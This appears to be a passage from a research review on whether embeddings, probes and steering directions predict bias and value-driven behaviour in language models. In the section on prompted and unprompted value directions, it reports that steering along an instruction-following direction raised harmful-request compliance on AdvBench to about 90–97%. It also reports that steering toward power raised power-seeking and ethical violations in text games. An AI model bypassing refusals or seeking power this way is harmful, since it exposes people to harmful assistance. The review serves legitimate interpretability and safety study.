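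Even before anyone altered the bias in the vectors, the choice of algorithm affected whether English hate speech detectors were more precise for abuse aimed at men or at women. Detectors built on fastText had precision 10 points higher for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women, while those built on word2vec had precision 4 points lower for abuse aimed at men. Both sets of vectors came from the same tweets.

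This evidence supports the sceptics more strongly because the systems used the vectors as input for every decision about a tweet. GPT does not use a proxy embedding from OpenAI as input for its answers, so if WEAT fails to predict behaviour even when the vectors are the system's input, it is less likely to succeed with a proxy.

A plausible reason for the failure is that a network trained on top of fixed vectors learns which of their features to use. It can ignore an association that doesn't help with the task, or pick up traces of gender that the WEAT word lists miss. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite 2019 work by Gonen and Goldberg on methods that remove a gender direction from word vectors. Words that had clustered because of gender still clustered afterwards, so a system could still recover the stereotype. Vectors with a projection of zero onto a moral direction could likewise still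 contain information about morality.

The study is now a historical starting point. It tested small classifiers built on fixed word vectors, none of which generated text. Its authors doubted that more complex networks would behave more predictably, but they did not test any.

### The same bias on both sides

The main objection to the study is that it often compared measures of different biases. Two of its three English WEAT lists concern school subjects, testing for example whether "algebra" lies closer to male words and "poetry" to female ones, while the coreference test concerns jobs. Embeddings could be biased about algebra but not about physicians, in which case a low correlation would be weak evidence against geometry predicting behaviour.

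*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the English experiments with words matched to each task. For coreference, they took the stereotypically male and female jobs from WinoBias, the dataset that supplies the test sentences, and used "he", "him", "she" and "her" as the attribute words. For hate speech, they calculated which words were most typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about each group, then chose from these by hand. They produced 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias, which gave them more than twice as many data points for each comparison as the earlier study had.

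| Criterion | Correlation with the original WEAT lists | Correlation with matched words |
|---|---|---|
| Gender gap in coreference | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Gender gap in hate speech detection | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Racial gap in hate speech detection | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

These are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. For coreference, matching the words turned a useless measure into a very good one. With the original lists, Katô and Miyao did not find even the moderate correlation that the earlier study reported for word2vec. Matching hardly helped for hate speech.

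Katô and Miyao suggest, only as a hypothesis, that the difference comes from the tasks. A coreference system has to link a pronoun to a job, and WEAT measures the link between those same words. But whether a tweet is hate speech depends on the rest of the tweet as well as on any hateful word in it.

The correlations around 0.9 are also less impressive than they look, because when the researchers changed the words used to measure bias, they also changed the words used to alter it. In the matched condition, they moved the WinoBias jobs towards or away from "he" and "she", then tested a system on sentences about those jobs. In the unmatched condition, they mostly moved other words, so the positions of the jobs presumably varied less, leaving less variation for WEAT to predict. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of a better measure from that of a more relevant manipulation.

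The other reason is that the measure's words came from the criterion's dataset, so the two were not independent. That is reasonable for finding out whether geometry and behaviour can ever agree, but it doesn't help a researcher predict untested behaviour, since she would not know which words to choose. Katô and Miyao themselves advise against replacing the coreference test with WEAT. Even when WEAT was zero, the systems showed a gap of around 0.1 in F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

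Researchers should match a moral direction to the behaviour they want to predict. A direction built from sentences about wars and rescues might predict how a model judges violence but not whether it adds false charges to an invoice.

### From word vectors to encoders

The dispute continued with encoders such as BERT, whose vectors depend on context. According to Katô and Miyao, Cao and colleagues compared bias measures in 19 pre-trained language models in 2022 and also found that it matters whether both measures concern the same bias. None of the models had gone through a procedure to reduce bias, so the comparison relied on existing differences between them. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, cite Cao and colleagues and a 2022 comparison of bias measures by Delobelle and colleagues as evidence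 that representations and behaviour still conflict in contextual models.

They also cite results that count against this view. Jin and colleagues found in 2021 that reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning also reduced it afterwards. Orgad and colleagues found in 2022 that a measure computed from a model's internal representations was a better indicator than WEAT of whether debiasing had worked. Jeliński and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive and note that the strongest negative results come from fixed word vectors.

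### Associations that do not reach decisions

Researchers can test current chat models differently, by asking for their associations directly. For example, they might give a model the words "home" and "career" and ask it to assign each to Julia or Ben. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, argue that such answers can stand in for internal representations that outsiders cannot see. They cite Bai and colleagues (2025) as showing that prompted associations predict real-world bias better than measures of a model's internals do.

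Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested whether prompted associations between Chilean surnames and social status affect models' decisions. Research on families in Santiago has found that some surnames cluster in wealthy neighbourhoods, so the experiment used 10 of these elite surnames, 10 common ones and 10 rare ones. The rare surnames were included to check whether the models simply treated unusual names as high-status.

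Eight models each answered 1,032 prompts. Some prompts measured association by having the model divide 100 probability points among possible outcomes for a person with a given surname, such as having attended a more or less prestigious university. Others measured treatment by having the model score applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Matched applications differed only in the name, so any difference in their scores came from the name or random variation.

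| Model | Extra high-status points for elite over common surnames | Difference in decision score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −0.034 |

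Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association but showed essentially no difference in its decisions. For five of the eight models, the effect on decisions counted as practically zero under a standard set in advance (within a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction). Results for the other three were imprecise or borderline, and elite names had no consistent advantage. Across models, the correlation between association and treatment was 0.20 (p = 0.63).

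With only eight models, that correlation is very uncertain. The usual formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.59 to 0.79, which is compatible with a strong relationship. A second analysis of 80 combinations of model and surname pair gave a correlation of 0.07. Both correlations are also limited by how little favouritism there was to predict. If hardly any model favours elite applicants, even an accurate measure cannot correlate well with favouritism.

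The finding about individual models is more secure than the correlation. Anyone who predicted from Gemini's 62-point association that it would favour elite applicants would have been wrong about these applications. The models had clear evidence about each applicant and, in the main test, explicit weights for combining it, so a surname could have little influence. It might have more influence when the request is vaguer, such as judging who seems trustworthy. Abdullah X had planned checks with repeated runs and English prompts, but cancelled them when spending passed a preset limit.

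This study uses no embeddings or hidden states, since both of its measures come from outputs. It is still relevant to embeddings, because even a geometric score that exactly reproduced the association a model expresses when asked would have predicted little about the model's decisions in this experiment. The models recognised the status of a name but did not act on it.

### Changing the association and watching the decisions

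Correlations across models leave open whether changing an association would change behaviour. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tried this with versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi, three families of open models. They asked questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as the options, and measured the gap between the probabilities of the two answers:

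gap = |p(stereotyped answer) − p(other answer)|

They rescaled the two probabilities to add to 1, so a gap of 0 means the model gives both answers the same probability. They then retrained each model to shrink the gap while keeping its responses to neutral prompts close to the original. The gap fell from 0.560 to 0.059 in Llama, from 0.614 to 0.092 in Gemma and from 0.418 to 0.029 in Phi.

Arzaghi and colleagues measured fairness between men and women in three classification tasks: predicting whether someone has a job, earns more than $50,000 or is a good credit risk. They fine-tuned both the original and the retrained models for these tasks and compared them on three measures of fairness. Fairness improved in 23 of the 27 comparisons and got worse in 4. In a separate test, they left the language models unchanged after the retraining and fed their internal vectors into a simple classifier,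 a modern version of the design with fixed word vectors. By the published figures, fairness improved in 24 of 27 comparisons.

For the fine-tuned models, the improvement was statistically significant on two of the three fairness measures, but it was usually small compared with the change in the association. Llama's gap on the loan-type questions fell by almost 90%, but its disparity in error rates on the employment task fell only from 0.275 to 0.265. On the credit task, the difference between the shares of men and women it classed as good risks more than doubled, from 0.050 to 0.118. Arzaghi and colleagues say their experiments do not establish a direct or steadily increasing relationship between the two kinds of bias.

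This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, but the comparison models had not been retrained at all, so some of the improvement could come from retraining in general rather than from the weaker stereotype. The "intrinsic" measure was also a set of answer probabilities, so the study shows that changing one kind of output tends to change another, not that a position in a vector space would have predicted either.

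How people adapt a model may also matter. Arzaghi and colleagues report that Cabello and colleagues (2023) found weak or negligible correlations between the two kinds of bias in fine-tuned models, while Mackraz and colleagues (2024) found stronger ones in models adapted only by prompting. The difference would make sense if fine-tuning lets a model learn new uses for its associations, as the classifiers built on word vectors did.

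### Scores from the model's own hidden states

Two recent studies come closer to the question about values because they take their scores from the hidden states of the models whose behaviour they test. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called BiasLens, which can measure whether a neutral concept, such as food in restaurant reviews, lies closer to positive or negative sentiment. This is more like a value scale than a measure of gender bias is.

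For each concept, they train a simple classifier at every layer to distinguish the hidden states of sentences about the concept from those of random sentences. The classifier's weights give a direction. They push the model's hidden states along this direction while it processes a neutral prompt, and record how the final layer changes. To make the change easier to interpret, they first pass the final layer through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features of which few are active at once. The bias score is then

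|cos(food, positive) − cos(food, negative)|

where each word stands for the vector of changes that its concept produced.

The researchers compared these scores with four measures of how unevenly the model classified the sentiment of real reviews. One of them, the F1 difference, is the gap in accuracy between reviews that mention a concept and reviews that do not. The table gives the rank correlations with BiasLens:

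| Model | F1 difference | Equal opportunity difference | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | −0.94 | −0.71 | 1.00 |

The abstract of the paper reports strong agreement, with correlations above 0.85, but only four of these twelve correlations are that high. Each compares two rankings of just six concepts, so 0.94 means that the rankings were identical except for one swap between neighbours, and −0.94 means that one was almost exactly the reverse of the other. Two unrelated rankings of six items would have a correlation of at least 0.89 in one direction or the other about 3% of the time, so one such result among twelve would not be very unusual. For the equal opportunity difference, the paper's text also gives figures of 0.43 and 0.60 for the two Gemma models,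 which differ from those in its table.

The behavioural measures did not agree with one another either. On Llama, the F1 difference correlated −0.83 with individual fairness, so no score could have matched both. Researchers who claim that a representation predicts behaviour therefore need to specify which kind they mean.

Jeliński and colleagues asked a narrower question: when fine-tuning changes a model's hidden states, does its behaviour change to match? Fine-tuning can rearrange the whole space, so a sentence's raw coordinates before and after are not comparable. Their solution is to use relative representations, which describe each sentence by its cosine similarities to a fixed list of anchor sentences:

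r(x) = [cos(x, anchor 1), cos(x, anchor 2), ..., cos(x, anchor 1000)]

Each model encodes the anchors itself, so the tenth number is the similarity to the tenth anchor in both models, even if the underlying coordinates have changed.

In this new space, they measured whether sentences about a social group lay closer to positive sentences, such as one calling a person trustworthy, or to negative ones. Each group's score is the change in this balance from the original model to the fine-tuned one. To get models with different amounts of bias, they fine-tuned one copy on harmful examples and another on harmless ones, then averaged the two copies' weights in five proportions. This gave seven models ranging from safe to harmful. They did this for Mistral, Llama and Gemma, once by retraining all the weights and once with LoRA, a method that needs less computation and makes more limited changes.

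Three benchmarks measured changes in harmful, stereotyped and toxic output. With three model families and two kinds of fine-tuning, this gave 18 settings, and the change in hidden states correlated with the change in behaviour in 15 of them. The strongest correlation had a size of 0.84, for Llama with full fine-tuning. The results were weakest for Gemma, where the correlation on one benchmark was only −0.04 under LoRA. The score could also be used to flag models whose bias had increased. Given one such model and one whose bias had not increased, it ranked them correctly 65% to 99% of the time, depending on the setting, compared with 50% for guessing.

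These are the best results for any measure based on hidden states in this group of studies, but the design made success easier. Blending in more of the harmful model should make the outputs more harmful and move the hidden states towards that model's, so any measure that changes steadily along the series will correlate with the benchmarks. The score did beat an older test based on raw cosines for all three families on two of the benchmarks, so it captures something that the older test misses. Predicting the behaviour of models that different developers had trained for different purposes would be a harder test.

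The method also needs access to the hidden states and an earlier version of the same model for comparison. It can show that a model has moved towards a negative view of some group since fine-tuning. A researcher studying how a single closed model ranks honesty against loyalty has neither, and so cannot use the method.

### Where the failures fall

| Study | What the researchers measured | Criterion | Result |
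|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Fixed word vectors | Gaps in coreference and hate speech detection | No reliable correlation |
| Katô and Miyao | Fixed word vectors, matched words | Gaps in coreference | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Katô and Miyao | Fixed word vectors, matched words | Gaps in hate speech detection | −0.23 to 0.33 |
| Cao and colleagues | 19 pre-trained language models | Bias in tasks such as toxicity detection | Depended on matching the biases |
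| Gao and colleagues | Hidden states | Uneven sentiment classification | −0.94 to 1.00, six concepts each |
| Jeliński and colleagues | Change in hidden states | Change in harmful, stereotyped or toxic output | Correlated in 15 of 18 settings |
| Arzaghi and colleagues | Answer probabilities, before and after retraining | Gender gaps in classification | Improved in 23 of 27 comparisons |
| Abdullah X | Associations given on request | Scores for matched applicants | 0.20 across eight models |

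The use of older technology probably doesn't explain why geometric measures fail. The clearest failures involve fixed word vectors, the older method, but in the same table fixed vectors with matched words also produced some of the highest correlations, and hidden states produced both very good and very bad ones.

The measures' success depended more on which behaviour they were tested against. They did well when the behaviour depended directly on the association, as when a system had to link "she" to a job, or when the researchers had pushed a whole model towards harmful output. They did badly when the system had other evidence to use, such as the rest of a tweet or an applicant's qualifications. The retraining study is a partial exception, because weakening a stereotype made decisions slightly fairer even though the models had plenty of other information about each person. Unreliable measurement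 also lowers correlations, so some of the failures may be due more to noise than to a weak link between geometry and behaviour.

If the pattern found in research on bias also holds for values, a moral direction should predict a model's ratings of actions better than its behaviour in a complicated task. None of these studies tested this with a value direction in hidden states.

None of these studies used a separate embedding model as a proxy for a closed generating model. In each study, the vectors came from the system being tested or served as its input. Sceptics therefore have reason to expect a proxy to do worse, but the studies give no estimate of how much worse.

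## The view that values must be measured inside the generating model

Some researchers look for a model's values only in its hidden states, because those states produce its answers. Neither the answers nor a proxy embedding, even if it resembles the hidden states, reveals how the model got from a question to an answer. A chatbot that advises an employee to report a fraud may be weighing the harm to the victims or repeating a phrase common in compliance manuals. The advice is the same either way, but a model that only repeats phrases may advise differently when the fraud takes an unfamiliar form.

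On this view, researchers who find a moral direction in a model's hidden states must also change the states along that direction and see whether the model's answers change, because a direction can track a value without affecting the output.

### How to find a direction, add it and remove it

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another, as in semantic projection, but with the generating model's own hidden states. The researcher runs the model on texts that express a value and on texts that don't, records the hidden states at one layer, and averages them over the tokens of each text. The difference-of-means direction at layer ℓ is then

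v = (average state at layer ℓ for texts that express the value) − (average state at layer ℓ for texts that do not)

Any difference between the two groups of texts remains in v, so if the texts that express benevolence are also longer, v will partly encode length.

The texts are often the model's own answers. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions drawn from a pool of 26,334 real user queries, then used GPT-4o-mini to sort the answers by whether they expressed a given value. A direction built this way reflects how the model's internal states change when it expresses the value itself, and they may change differently when it reads about someone else's good deeds.

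Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden states while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original state and α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes the model towards the value and a negative one away from it. The researcher compares the model's answers with and without the push. Any large enough push will change something, so a careful researcher also tries pushes of the same size in unrelated directions.

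Directional ablation removes the direction instead. The researcher first divides v by its length to get a unit vector u, then subtracts the part of each state that lies along u:

h' = h − (h·u)u

If h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then h·u = 3 and the new state is (0, 4). The model keeps everything else it had computed but can no longer distinguish states by their position along u. Subtracting twice as much reverses the component:

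h' = h − 2(h·u)u

This turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4). The state moves from the good side to the same distance on the bad side, and its length stays 5, whereas plain ablation shortened it to 4. Cho and colleagues used ablation to test whether models use a morality direction when they rate grammar and prices.

Both formulas treat zero as neutral, which it may not be. Suppose good deeds have an average projection of 7 and bad deeds an average of 5. Ablation moves all of them to 0 and reversal moves them to −7 and −5, so in either case later layers receive states unlike any they normally handle. If the answers then change, the strangeness of the states might be the cause. One remedy is to set every projection to the overall average m, here 6:

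h' = h − (h·u − m)u

Adding a direction tests whether it can influence a model's answers, while removing it tests whether the model was relying on it. The two tests can disagree, as they did in *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026), which examines a direction for valence (how good or bad a situation is) in a language model that acts in mazes. A push of natural size along this direction changed more of the model's actions than pushes of the same size in unrelated directions. Removing the direction changed some individual actions but barely changed the overall difference in behaviour between matched cases announced as good and as bad. After a round of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, removal at three sites in the network reduced that difference by 19%, so most of it must have reached the model's actions by other routes. Testing only by adding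 the direction would have overestimated how much the model depended on it.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from hidden states. The simplest kind is linear:

prediction = w·h + b

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best reproduce a set of labels, such as human ratings of how wrong actions are. If the probe then predicts the ratings of new actions, the hidden states must contain information about wrongness.

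A probe's ability to read information from a hidden state doesn't establish that the model uses that information. Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates, h = (a, m), where a determines the model's answer and m records how wrong the deed is. A probe that reads m will predict the moral ratings perfectly, yet a researcher could set m to any number without affecting the answer. Real networks plausibly hold a lot of such information, because they process text before it is clear which information they will need. A model processing a novel may record that a character is cruel because this helps it predict what his neighbours say about him, but that record need not affect the advice the model gives when someone asks for it.

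Training can also change a model's answers without a matching change in a probe's results. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked an Olmo 3 language model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The model's accuracy at recalling obligations from its context fell from 0.590 to 0.510, and by the late steps it no longer preferred the correct obligation. A probe refitted during training showed no downward trend. The researchers note that failing to detect a trend doesn't prove the information stayed the same, but anyone relying on the probe would have missed the decline in the model's answers.

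A layer may also contain information in a form that the model's output step cannot yet decode. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied simple completions such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," in Gemma 2 2B, a model with 26 layers. A small nonlinear probe could recover the correct next word for 91% of these sequences from layer 5, but applying the model's own output step to the intermediate states recovered none before layer 18. Steering at the middle layer, the usual choice, had almost no effect on these sequences, while steering at layer 24 worked well.

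Here the model did later use the information, since it completed 78% of the sequences correctly. A failed intervention is therefore also ambiguous, because the model may not use the information, or later layers may have to transform it before a simple intervention can affect the answer.

### Recognising a value and choosing by it

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used probes and steering to study ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value they collected 800 short passages of abstract discussion, half of them relevant to the value, and had GPT-4o score every word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. They trained a probe at each layer to predict these scores and kept the best one. The correlation between predictions and scores usually peaked in the middle layers.

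They then applied the probes to three kinds of text: abstract passages held back from training, stories about concrete events, and written reasoning about a decision. One story about curiosity, for example, describes children who spend hours deciphering a diary from the attic, without naming the value. In all six models and for all three kinds of text, probes gave higher scores to texts about their own value than to texts about the other nine. The probes had learned only from abstract passages, so a model's states when it reads a definition of courage must have something in common with its states when it reads about a brave act.

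To steer the model, Zhang and colleagues pushed its states along the probe's weights w and measured the probability of each answer. For stories, the model judged whether the text was relevant to the value. For dilemmas, it chose between two actions, one of which fitted the value. Stronger pushes towards a value made the model more likely to judge a story relevant and to choose the fitting action, and pushes away made both less likely. For abstract passages, the average probability of judging a passage relevant stayed near 50% however hard they pushed. They suggest that abstract values serve as "stable anchors" in the model, while judgements of particular cases can change.

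Zhang and colleagues' selection of cases could also explain this result. They dropped stories and dilemmas on which the unsteered model was already nearly certain, but kept such cases among the abstract passages, where almost all the judgements were close to a certain yes or no. Steering that shifts the log-odds of an answer by 1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.99 only to 0.996, so it would have almost no visible effect where the model is already nearly certain. They themselves observe that polarised cases resist steering. To show that abstraction makes the difference, they would need to test abstract passages on which the model is undecided.

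The dilemmas are the most useful part of the study for predicting behaviour, because judging whether a story is relevant to courage only requires recognising courage. The model's choices shifted with the value direction, at least where it had been close to indifferent. The result is weaker evidence about the choices that a model makes with confidence, which are presumably most of those that matter in deployment.

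### Values expressed with and without instructions

A model can express a value because its training disposed it to or because a prompt tells it to. Han and colleagues built a direction for each case for ten of Schwartz's values. They got unprompted answers by leaving the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) empty, and prompted answers by using it to tell the model which value to prioritise. The two directions for the same value overlapped but were far from identical.

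To separate the overlap from the rest, they subtracted from each direction its projection onto the other:

v(unprompted only) = v(unprompted) − [v(unprompted)·v(prompted) / |v(prompted)|²] v(prompted)

This is the same operation as ablation, applied to a direction instead of a hidden state. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with all four directions and gave it versions of Schwartz's questionnaire, once with fixed answer options and once with free-text answers, which GPT-4o scored. For English, the table gives the average change in score over the ten values.

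| Direction added | Fixed answers (6-point scale) | Free text (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.52 |

A change of around two points on a six-point scale is large. Directions built from English answers also worked on questionnaires in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they don't just represent certain English words. On the fixed-answer questionnaire, the remainder of the prompted direction was still effective after the subtraction, while the remainder of the unprompted direction had little effect. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that prompting adds something the unprompted direction lacks. In free text, however, the two remainders worked about equally well, so the difference depends on the form of the test.

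They identify the addition as a general tendency to follow instructions. When they subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one for each value, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. They then steered models along the average difference while giving them harmful requests and a system prompt that encouraged compliance. On AdvBench, the success rate of these requests rose from 13.3% to 97.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.0% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, so a direction derived from values such as tradition and security also made the models more obedient.

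Questionnaires would not have exposed this failure of discriminant validity. A researcher who finds a "benevolence" direction by asking a model to play a benevolent character will partly measure how well the model follows instructions. Reading hidden states doesn't prevent this mistake, but intervening on them helped Han and colleagues find it.

They also tested steering on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores models on power-seeking and ethical violations in text-based games. Steering towards power increased both scores, and steering towards benevolence decreased both. This result is valuable because most of the evidence about value directions comes from questionnaires and dilemmas rather than longer courses of action. However, it shows the effect of steering a model along a direction, not whether an unsteered model's position on that direction predicts how it will play.

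### Many directions for one behaviour

If the hidden states contain a system of values, steering a model towards one value should also affect the others. Steering it towards benevolence should strengthen universalism and weaken power, as the Schwartz value circle predicts. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 values and about 26,000 questions, each paired with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral.

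They subtracted the average of the 20 directions from each direction, computed the cosine for each of the 190 pairs, and compared the results with the cosines that an evenly spaced circle would produce:

expected cosine = cos(18° × number of steps between the two values)

Neighbours are 18° apart and should have a cosine of 0.95, while opposites are ten steps (180°) apart and should have a cosine of −1. The table gives the rank correlation between actual and expected cosines for two versions of Qwen3.5-9B. The base version has only been pretrained, and the instruct version has also been post-trained.

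| How the researchers obtained the directions | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden states | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Difference computed in sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Trained to raise the probability of the desired answers (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Trained on preferences between answers (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 |

The methods that compare average states recovered part of the circle, while those that train a direction to produce the desired answers recovered hardly any of it, although both steered the model towards the target value about equally well. This is evidence against the view that a successful intervention identifies the model's own representation of a value. Many directions can make a model choose benevolent answers, and some apparently do so without resembling benevolence in any other way.

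Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value in turn and measured the effect on the other 19. Directions that fitted the circle better also had effects that fitted it better, raising compatible values and lowering opposing ones. Across all methods and two models, fit to the circle correlated with this pattern more strongly than success on the target value did, by 0.06 on one measure and 0.18 on another. The first gap is small. Some relationship between the directions' fit and their effects is also almost inevitable, because if the directions for benevolence and universalism are nearly parallel, adding one is nearly the same as adding the other.

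A fit to the circle therefore helps to predict the side effects of steering, but not whether steering will reach its target. The fit is also not unique to hidden states, since Pellert and colleagues' best embedding model also reproduced much of the circle.

All the methods in the study fitted the circle less well after instruction tuning. This matters more for proxies because it suggests that post-training changes the geometry a proxy embedding is meant to match.

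### Predicting choices and changes in values

Steering studies show that researchers can change the text a model produces, but they don't show that measurements of its hidden states predict how it will behave.

A model's pattern of choices is one suitable criterion. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, tests whether a model's choices across many scenarios fit a consistent utility function, a scale that gives each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. They found that more capable models make more coherent choices in this sense. Coherent choices are a better criterion than single ratings because a scale fitted to many comparisons depends less on any one prompt.

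In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the researchers fitted a scale of this kind to a model's choices between pairs of tasks and then tried to read it from the hidden states. Their probe finds weights w that minimise

sum over tasks of (utility − w·h − b)² + λ|w|²

The last term penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit its training examples by coincidence. They took the hidden states from prompts that contained a single task, at the marker that opens the model's turn, so the states could not encode which of two options the model was about to pick. The probe predicted the utilities best from layer 31 of 62, and they report that it captured preferences beyond what descriptive features of the tasks could explain. This is close to what a value measure should do, since the probe is tested against what the model chooses rather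 than what people think of the tasks. The strict version of the view would still require an intervention to show that the model uses this direction when it chooses.

Other researchers try to forecast how training will change a model. Chen and colleagues introduced an influential method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They took responses that show a trait and responses that show its opposite, computed the difference of means at each layer, and kept the layer whose direction steered the model most strongly on new questions. To forecast the effect of a training set, a researcher can compare its responses with those the model would have given anyway:

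forecast = average over examples of [h(training response) − h(model's own response)]·v

If the training responses lie further along the flattery direction than the model's own responses, training should make the model more flattering. Chen and colleagues compared how several datasets affected the same trait.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study from the MATS research programme, turns the comparison round and asks which of 265 values a single dataset will strengthen or weaken. The criterion came from 43,960 user queries, each of which set two values against each other. A language model judged which value each response favoured more, and the researchers converted these results into a score s for each value with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank chess players:

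probability that value i beats value j = 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

Researchers scored Olmo 3 7B and other models before and after training. They then tried to predict the ranking of the changes from only the training data and the model before training, using hidden states, gradients (the direction in which each example would push the states during training) or OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The predictions were mostly better than chance. Hidden states gave the most consistent results and did better for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses with one marked as preferred. Embeddings did better for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses.

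The embedding model has no connection with Olmo, yet it could predict from the texts alone what Olmo would learn when the training texts openly displayed certain values. Training Olmo on buggy code weakened some of its safety-related values. The embeddings failed to predict this because the texts were ordinary programming exchanges, while hidden states predicted it moderately well. A separate embedding model can therefore evaluate the values a text expresses, but apparently cannot predict what else a particular model will learn from it.

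The good predictions may also have a simpler explanation than changes in 265 distinct values. Many of the tested values are associated with refusing requests, so a model that becomes more willing to comply will score lower on all of them at once. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, predicted the changes during Olmo's DPO stage with a rank correlation of 0.741, but found that a reduced tendency to refuse accounted for most of the change. They think the method probably detected this one tendency. The method still predicted behaviour successfully, but in much less detail than the correlation suggests.

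The larger study describes its results as "somewhat inconclusive", and one failed prediction shows why. The researchers trained Olmo on pairs of responses meant to teach harmlessness. The preferred response in each pair was safer than the rejected one, so the method predicted that the model would become safer, but it became less safe. The method compared the two responses only with each other, and the preferred responses were still more harmful than what Olmo would have written by itself.

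Retraining tests more directly whether a probe has found the cause of a behaviour. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire examined an OLMo 2 model that had started to comply with certain harmful requests during DPO. They used probes to identify the training examples responsible, and retraining the model without them significantly reduced the behaviour.

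### A direct comparison of hidden states and embeddings

In the largest and most recent comparison of the two approaches, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They trained four open base models on one value at a time, using 49 of the values for the comparison, and measured how each round of training affected all 66. The behavioural test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values supported different actions.

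If a model acts on value 2 in a share a of the relevant scenarios before training on value 1, and in a share a' afterwards, the effect is

G = (a' − a)/(1 − a) when the share rises, and (a' − a)/a when it falls

A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 gives 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.60 to 0.30 gives −0.5.

To predict these effects, Liu and colleagues computed a vector for each value and took the cosine between the vectors for each pair of values. If two vectors are similar, training on one value should strengthen the other. With the best methods based on hidden states, the cosines had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. With embeddings of the values' written descriptions, the correlation was 0.05, which makes them almost useless for prediction. Even a perfect cosine-based method could have reached only about 0.89, because a cosine is the same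 in both directions, while training on honesty might affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

This is the clearest evidence so far that hidden states predict changes in behaviour better than embeddings do, but the gap between 0.45 and 0.05 comes partly from a difference in inputs. The embedding method used descriptions of values, such as a definition of honesty, while the other methods used examples of responses for and against each value. When Liu and colleagues gave the same embedding model those responses and subtracted one group's embeddings from the other's, its correlation rose substantially, although the hidden states still did significantly better. The embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, is also small and free to download, and the commercial embeddings that researchers use as proxies for closed models might do better.

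A rank correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks, even with full access to the model. Researchers could use such a measure to decide which combinations of values to test first, but not to replace the tests.

### When interventions mislead

Steering a model strongly along a value direction can damage unrelated abilities. Han and colleagues found that stronger steering raised scores on the values questionnaire but lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. They used the strongest steering that lowered the MMLU score by less than five points. Zhang and colleagues report preliminary signs that steering stops working when it is too strong. If a heavily steered model makes a different moral choice, it may only have become worse at understanding the question. Tests on unrelated tasks can reveal this, and they should accompany any claim about values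 that rests on steering.

Steering also works for some concepts and fails for others. Billa tried to predict which by applying the model's own output step at intermediate layers and measuring the share of prompts for which it already gave the right answer. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, the highest share at any layer correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model. Steering worked well for continents, which had a high share, but had little effect on whether a number is odd or even, where the share was close to zero.

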